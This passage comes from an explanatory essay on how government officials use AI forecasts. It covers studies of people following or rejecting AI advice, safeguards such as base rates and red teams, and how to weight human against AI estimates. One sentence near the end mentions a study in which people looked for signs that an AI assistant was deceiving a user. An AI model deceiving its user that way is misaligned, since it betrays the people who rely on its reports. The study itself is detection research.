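| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

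Kahn and colleagues see the first row as a sign that training can reduce overreliance. The cadets were also better at the task, and people who know the answer have less reason to follow bad advice. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The gap in overreliance remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the two groups took the test three years apart and differed in many other ways, so training is only one possible explanation.

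The second row is more striking because both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, and the cadets did no better than anyone else. Some of them may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of AI, but people who reject a correct warning for either reason lose its benefit.

Small obstacles can also lead people to ignore advice. In part of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, players had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They got the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code, but only 25% with a ten-character one. Twenty of the 69 players never got it. The tasks changed along with the codes, so the longer code may not explain the whole decline. Still, a ministry that requires a separate login to see its AI forecasts should expect many staff not to look at them.

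### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Many organisations would start by asking analysts to record their own estimate before they see the AI's. The city game and the aircraft experiments both worked this way, but neither included a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell from them whether the practice helps. It could make people more attached to their first answer. The best argument for it is that it records what analysts thought before the AI could influence them. Without that record, nobody can later test whether the analysts' views added anything.

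Telling people how well the forecaster has performed seems to help some of them. In the aircraft experiments, some participants read that the AI or analyst had undergone extensive testing, and others read that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that testing had been extensive (8.5% compared with 4.6%). For comparable members of the public, the rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). A brief note about the forecaster's record may therefore have little effect on untrained readers.

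Doing the arithmetic for the reader would be safer. Alongside the AI's 20%, the page could show the base rate of 5%, the combined figure of 8.9% and a note that the system has no scored forecasts of coups. Nobody has yet tested this format on officials. The note matters because a run of accurate forecasts can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people followed wrong advice more often when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An official who has seen an AI correctly forecast parliamentary votes for a year may be especially unprepared for its mistakes about coups.

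The AI's written reasoning is a less reliable safeguard than it looks. Harford observes that language models, like experts, are good at producing plausible justifications for their answers. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs get people to verify the output independently. For example, an official could pick the two facts that matter most to the forecast, such as whether soldiers have gone unpaid, and check them with another source.

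Another common safeguard is to require someone to argue the opposing case. Intelligence agencies do this through structured analytic techniques, set procedures for challenging a conclusion. They include red teams, whose members argue from an opponent's point of view, and analysis of competing hypotheses, which rates how well the evidence fits each of several explanations. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND review, said the agencies had made little effort to find out whether these techniques improve analysis.

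The few experiments in the review had mixed results. Folker's 2000 study of military analysts found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments. In 2004, Cheikes and colleagues found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes), but only among people without a professional intelligence background. An important decision still justifies the small effort of making a contrary case, which may reveal a fact that everyone missed, but having done so isn't a reason to trust the forecast more.

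An independent second forecast is more useful if it comes from a different kind of source. Two AI forecasters often use the same news and make the same mistakes, so a colleague who hasn't seen the first forecast is usually a better choice. In the city game, players who saw two AI suggestions gave them a combined weight of 0.65, the same as they gave the city's AI system alone. Seeing a second AI suggestion doesn't seem to have led them to abandon their own view, although one experiment of this size can't establish that.

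Advisers can undermine all of these safeguards by adjusting their forecasts to influence the reader, and Liu and Sinchaisri show mathematically why they might. Suppose a minister believes the risk is 5% and gives an adviser's figure a weight of one half. An adviser who wants the minister to end up at 20% has to say 35%. If the minister may also consult a personal AI that gives a low figure, the adviser's best strategy is to exaggerate further. The minister might then make the right decision this time, but the adviser's record would be useless for setting future weights. The organisation should record the original AI forecast and the adviser's honest estimate, and keep any argument for acting separate from both.

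The case for review dates rests more on experience than on experiments. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Joseph Matveyenko describes building a baseline before assigning a probability, then revisiting the question as new information appears. A review date also protects against relying on an outdated forecast, such as one from March that is still on a briefing slide in September. The embassy should plan extra reviews after events that could take the risk across its threshold, such as the dismissal of an army chief.

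Finally, a named person should answer for the decision. None of the experiments above tested this, and it could backfire if that person chooses whatever is easiest to defend. An official will follow the AI too often if blamed only for departing from it, and will ignore its warnings if blamed only for false alarms. The official should therefore write down the reason for following or rejecting the forecast, and reviewers should look at ignored warnings as well as mistaken actions. The people who set the rules are also responsible, because a junior official who trusts an AI too much may only be following them. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation's procedures could require staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants.

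### Whether people improve an AI's forecast

Good Judgment uses AI to help write questions and reports but always keeps people involved in its forecasts for clients. This suits a company that sells human forecasts, but it is also reasonable if people and AI systems make different mistakes. How much a person adds depends on the size of each one's typical error and the correlation between their errors. If neither is biased, the best weight for the person's forecast is:

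Weight = (a² − r × a × h) ÷ (a² + h² − 2 × r × a × h)

Here a is the AI's typical error, h is the person's, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the AI is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and an analyst by 15, with a correlation of 0.3. The analyst's forecast should get a weight of about 0.23, which reduces the combined error to 9.3 points. With equal weights, the error rises to 10.2, which is worse than using the AI alone. If the correlation is 0.67 or more, the analyst's forecast should get no weight. A less accurate analyst can still improve the combined forecast, but people who settle on the midpoint in a meeting may lose that benefit.

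There is some evidence that people make good advice worse. In one part of the city game, where players saw two ordinary AI suggestions, the average of the two had an error of 25.0 and the players' final forecasts had an error of 30.3. The size of the gap means little, because each player played only one round and the advice was invented. But the result is still a reason to compare the final forecast with the AI's original, as well as with what the person would have forecast alone.

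Xu and colleagues made that comparison on a much larger set of questions, again outside forecasting. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the human participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. A system that used each side's confidence to choose between their answers was right 69.3% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing would have reached about 78%. Those questions were hard to identify because the AI was often confident when it was wrong. The study was too small to tell whether the 0.4-point gain over the AI alone was real, and experts might have added more than these participants did.

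When participants looked for signs that an AI assistant was deceiving a user, they were better than the AI at noticing social manipulation but worse at noticing technical threats such as suspicious links. Diplomats might similarly contribute their knowledge of particular leaders to a ministry's forecasts. The ministry could let staff change an AI forecast when they can name a fact the system didn't have, and score both versions. If the changes don't improve accuracy after a few hundred ordinary questions, the ministry should stop allowing them on questions of that kind.

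Human input may also become less valuable as AI improves. Schoenegger and colleagues point to chess, where people playing with computers had an advantage over computers alone from roughly 1994 to 2004, before computers became much stronger than any human. People could similarly stop improving AI forecasts on questions with plentiful public information, though this may take longer where the important facts come from private conversations.

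People still have work to do even if they can't improve the forecast probability. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) advises US intelligence analysts to use forecasting to complement scenario planning, red teams and similar techniques. It says forecasting contributes clearer questions and a more precise expression of uncertainty. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, likewise says that agencies should introduce crowd forecasting to complement traditional analysis. It adds that such programmes will deliver value only if they account for incentives within and between agencies.

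RAND's 2016 review found little evidence that the traditional techniques make analysis more accurate, so there is little reason to let them overrule a well-tested forecast. They are more useful for finding questions to ask. For example, a scenario exercise about a coup might lead the embassy to ask whether the airport would stay open, which could matter more to its staff than the chance of a coup.

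Harford argues that making a forecast is valuable in itself. He compares it to writing an essay, where someone who gets a language model to do the work misses the thinking involved in drafting and redrafting. A good scenario exercise brings experts and decision makers together to think about uncertainty in a structured way, which is useful whether or not the result is accurate. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes finding that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind.

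This is a good reason for people to keep forecasting, but it doesn't justify using a less accurate forecast. An embassy could have its staff forecast the few questions that matter most to its plans, discuss their reasons, and only then look at the AI's answers. The embassy would lose little by letting the AI alone forecast the hundreds of routine questions that nobody has time to discuss.
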